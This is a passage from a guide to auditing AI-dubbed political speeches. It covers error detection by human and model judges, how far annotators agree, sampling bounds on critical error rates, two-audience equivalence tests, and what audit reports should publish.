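| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

The annotator was clearly better in the first three languages, where many systems had used the wrong language, dialect or script. The automatic raters scored 84% for Arabic, only 8 points above a control metric that never saw the translation. The control apparently scored that high because catastrophes were so common that flagging everything worked fairly well. For Russian, even the two people hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic.

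In 2026 WMT added a task close to what a publisher needs, which is to identify segments that can go out without further human work. To count as error-free, a segment must score at least 85 and contain no marked errors, including errors of style and register. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe why it is hard to choose a pass mark for such a task. They could tune a judge on the 2025 ratings, but WMT had since changed its annotation method, so the best pass mark might have changed too. They therefore preferred a judge whose performance varied little with the pass mark, even if its best performance was slightly lower. A publisher should set its pass mark using its own annotated dubs, and test it again for each new language.

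Emotion is harder to judge. The model judge in the STEB benchmark, which works from written descriptions of the clips, agrees moderately well with listeners. Cheng and colleagues also had a model score both recordings directly from the audio. Its scores had a correlation with people's of 0.04 for emotion, which is indistinguishable from chance, and −0.01 for laughter and other non-verbal sounds. An auditor shouldn't assume that a model can judge tone just because it accepts audio.

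Checking stress from text works better. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1's judgments of emphasis matched the majority view of seven native speakers 87% of the time. But it was judging stress marks in a written translation, so it would have passed Dub B if the script had marked *Banken* and the synthesizer had failed to stress the word.

### How far annotators agree

Human annotators are the standard for judging metrics, but they disagree a good deal. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100. Two annotators who scored the same translation differed by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the procedure and the group of annotators. When annotators unknowingly scored a translation twice, their two scores differed by 6 to 14 points. With a pass mark of 85, a translation that one annotator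 scores at 90 could easily fail with another.

In the same study, annotators disagreed less when they saw three translations side by side. The gap between them fell from 20 points to 17, and the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54. An error in one translation can alert the annotator to a similar error in another. The broadcaster should therefore have its auditors compare Dub A and Dub B together, since A's missing "probably" is more obvious next to a version that has the word.

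*Hy-MT3* reports a similar spread. Ten annotators with degrees in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Tencent's own model judge, run ten times, varied by only 3.3 points, but it could have repeated the same mistake in every run. In comparisons between two translations, the judge matched the experts' verdict 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator and 61.3% for the best one.

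An audit depends more on whether people find the serious errors than on scores. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists independently mark errors in each of 600 English-to-Russian translations. They also tested a combination of three language models, with another model merging their findings.

| Rater | Share of experts' errors found | Share of experts' severe errors found |
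|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 47% | 65% |
| Annotators from WMT's own evaluation | 12% | 27% |
| Combined language models | 60% | 82% |

Some of the gap between experts reflects different opinions rather than oversights. Still, an audit by one expert could miss about a third of the errors a colleague would call severe. The result for WMT's annotators is more worrying because researchers grade metrics against such annotations, so a metric that correctly marks an error the annotator overlooked gets a lower score.

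The language models were better than a single expert at finding severe errors and cost about a twentieth as much, although the experts agreed more often on which of two translations was better overall (75% against 69%). The combination can't replace people, because it processes only text and can't detect Dub B's misplaced stress. It makes sense to have models check every sentence and flag suspected errors, and to have people listen to the dub and decide.

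### How many sentences to check

Suppose an auditor checks 300 segments chosen at random from a broadcaster's dubs and finds no critical error. The true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 segments is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The broadcaster can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.) At a rate of 1%, an hour-long speech of 500 sentences would contain five critical errors.

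The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every critical error in the sample. If the auditor notices only 65%, the share of severe errors noticed in Popov and colleagues' study, the upper bound rises to about 1.5%. A second auditor would help, but less than if the two missed errors independently, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors.

Random sampling often misses rare errors. If one segment in 500 contains a critical error, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The auditor would need to check about 1,500 segments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

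Sampling works even worse for a single speech. If a 500-sentence speech contains exactly one critical error, a random sample of 100 sentences will miss it 80% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 475 sentences, so it makes sense to check all 500.

An auditor should therefore check every high-stakes passage and a sample of the rest. High-stakes passages include promises, denials, threats, insults, irony, names, numbers, anything that affects people's rights or safety, and any sentence the broadcaster plans to use as a clip. All four of the finance minister's sentences qualify. In a long budget speech, perhaps 80 of 500 sentences would qualify, and the auditor could listen to those 80 and to 100 of the other 420.

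Critical errors can also turn up in harmless passages, such as the greeting in which Modi was wrongly made to mention anti-India campaigns. Model judges can check the sentences outside the sample at little cost and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. The auditor should still check a random sample of the sentences the models passed, to find out what they miss.

Samples should come from many speeches. A system that gets a minister's name wrong will probably repeat the error throughout a speech, so 300 segments from three speeches provide much less information than 300 from a hundred.

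### Asking two audiences the same questions

The methods so far compare recordings or texts, but a misrepresentation depends on what people believe after hearing a dub. In a two-audience test, native speakers of the source language hear the original, people in the target audience hear the dub, and both groups answer the same questions about the speaker. For the finance minister, the questions could include:

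- How certain is it that the government will balance the budget next year?
- Did she suggest that someone other than the banks may have been promised a tax cut?
- Did she suggest that the banks may get something other than a tax cut?
- What does she think of the way her predecessor handled money?
- How angry was she, from 1 to 7?

The auditor should write the questions from the brief before hearing the dub. The first should be open, such as "What did she say about the banks?", so that the other questions don't suggest the answers. The test can't detect an error that no question covers or show which word caused a difference, but it can catch a wrong tone or stress that text-based methods miss.

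The results are easy to misread. Suppose 40 people hear the original and another 40 hear Dub B, and both groups are asked whether someone other than the banks may have been promised a tax cut. In the first group, 28 people (70%) say yes, compared with 20 (50%) in the second. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 41. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

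A publisher might truthfully announce that the test found no significant difference between Dub B and the original, even though Dub B is faulty. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 41 points. With so few listeners, the test could not distinguish a good dub from a bad one, so a publisher could get almost any dub through the test by recruiting too few people.

Before the test, the auditor sets an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter, for instance 10 percentage points in either direction. The dub passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. This puts the burden of proof on the dub, because an inconclusive result counts as a failure. The standard version uses a 90% interval, which amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

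| Dub | Listeners per group | Yes, original | Yes, dub | 90% interval for the difference | Within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dub B | 40 | 70% | 50% | 2 to 38 | No |
| Corrected dub | 400 | 70% | 67% | −2 to 8 | Yes |
| Corrected dub | 4,000 | 70% | 67% | 1 to 5 | Yes |

In the last row, the difference is statistically significant by the ordinary test because 4,000 listeners per group are enough to detect a three-point gap. The dub still passes, since the auditor decided in advance that a gap of that size would not matter.

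Auditors should set the margin separately for each question, according to how much a difference would matter. A gap of ten points may be tolerable for whether the minister seemed dry, but it is probably too large for whether she promised to balance the budget. Smaller margins require more listeners. If the true figure is 70% for both the original and the dub, the auditor needs about 360 listeners per group for an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 10 points, and four times as many at a margin of 5. A broadcaster can't run tests this large for each evening's news, but a platform could run one before it introduces a new voice model, and a government could run one for a speech that announces a ceasefire.

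The two audiences also differ in ways unrelated to the dub. German viewers may find sarcasm from a finance minister more surprising than her own voters do, and mock jurors formed different impressions of young witnesses even when the interpreting was verbatim. A third group, Germans who hear the original with carefully checked subtitles, helps show whether the dub is responsible for a difference in impressions. If both this group and the dub group find the minister ruder than her voters do, the cause is probably the audience or translation itself. If only the dub group does, the synthetic voice is a likely cause.

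### Who should audit

The auditor should be someone who didn't make the dub and has no stake in how the speaker comes across. For daily checks, a broadcaster can use an editor who didn't work on the translation, and a few times a year it can bring in outside translators to check that editor's work. If a minister's office commissioned the dub, someone outside the office should decide whether it meets the brief. For automatic dubbing, only the platform can draw a random sample of everything it has published, so it should give outside auditors one and let them publish what they find.

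At least two auditors should listen to each high-stakes passage and mark errors separately before comparing notes. Ideally, one is a native speaker of the source language and the other is a native speaker of the target language. If the dub loses the original's sarcasm, the first is more likely to recognize the sarcasm in the original, and the second is more likely to notice that the dub sounds sincere.

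Automatic metrics should also be independent of the systems they score. Developers often train translation systems to score well on a particular metric, which then overrates them. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems most likely to have been trained this way, COMET's agreement with human judgments of which systems were better rose from 0.709 to 0.770. They warned developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. A publisher should ask the toolmaker which metrics it used and evaluate the dub with a different one.

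Publishers can also test their auditors. WMT invites researchers to write "challenge sets" of examples that current metrics are likely to get wrong, then runs the metrics on them. A broadcaster could similarly take copies of old dubs and plant errors such as a missing "not", a softened insult or a stress on the wrong word. If the auditors find 16 of 20 planted errors, the broadcaster can estimate that they miss about a fifth of real ones, and adjust its upper bound accordingly.

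### What to publish and when to correct

An average quality score tells the public very little about whether a politician has been misquoted. An audit report should instead contain:

- the brief, and the versions of the translation model and the synthetic voice
- how many segments the auditors checked in full, how many they sampled, and how they chose them
- who the auditors were, and how many planted errors they found
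- every critical error, with the original and the dubbed wording side by side and a link to both recordings
- the upper bound on the rate of critical errors, separately for each language
- for a two-audience test, the questions, the margins and the full confidence intervals

Reporting languages separately matters because a platform could otherwise hide a high error rate in Kannada behind thousands of good dubs in Spanish.

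A single confirmed critical error should trigger a correction of the dub, however low the overall error rate is. Dub A fails because of the missing "probably" alone. If the two auditors disagree about whether an error is critical, the publisher should subtitle the sentence until other native speakers of both languages have listened to it. A complaint that quotes the original and the dub should be treated like an auditor's finding, since bilingual viewers have often found errors first.

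When a critical error appears in a random sample, the auditor should check the rest of that speech and search the system's other dubs for the same mistake. Finding one error in 300 segments, rather than none, raises the upper bound on the error rate from about 1% to 1.6%. If a two-audience test gives an interval entirely outside the margin, the publisher should re-record the passage. If the interval is only partly outside the margin, the test is inconclusive, and the publisher should recruit more listeners or use subtitles.

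A new version of either the translation model or the voice should trigger a new audit, even if the toolmaker describes the change as minor. Song and colleagues greatly improved the placement of stress by retraining the synthesizer alone, and an update could also make it worse.
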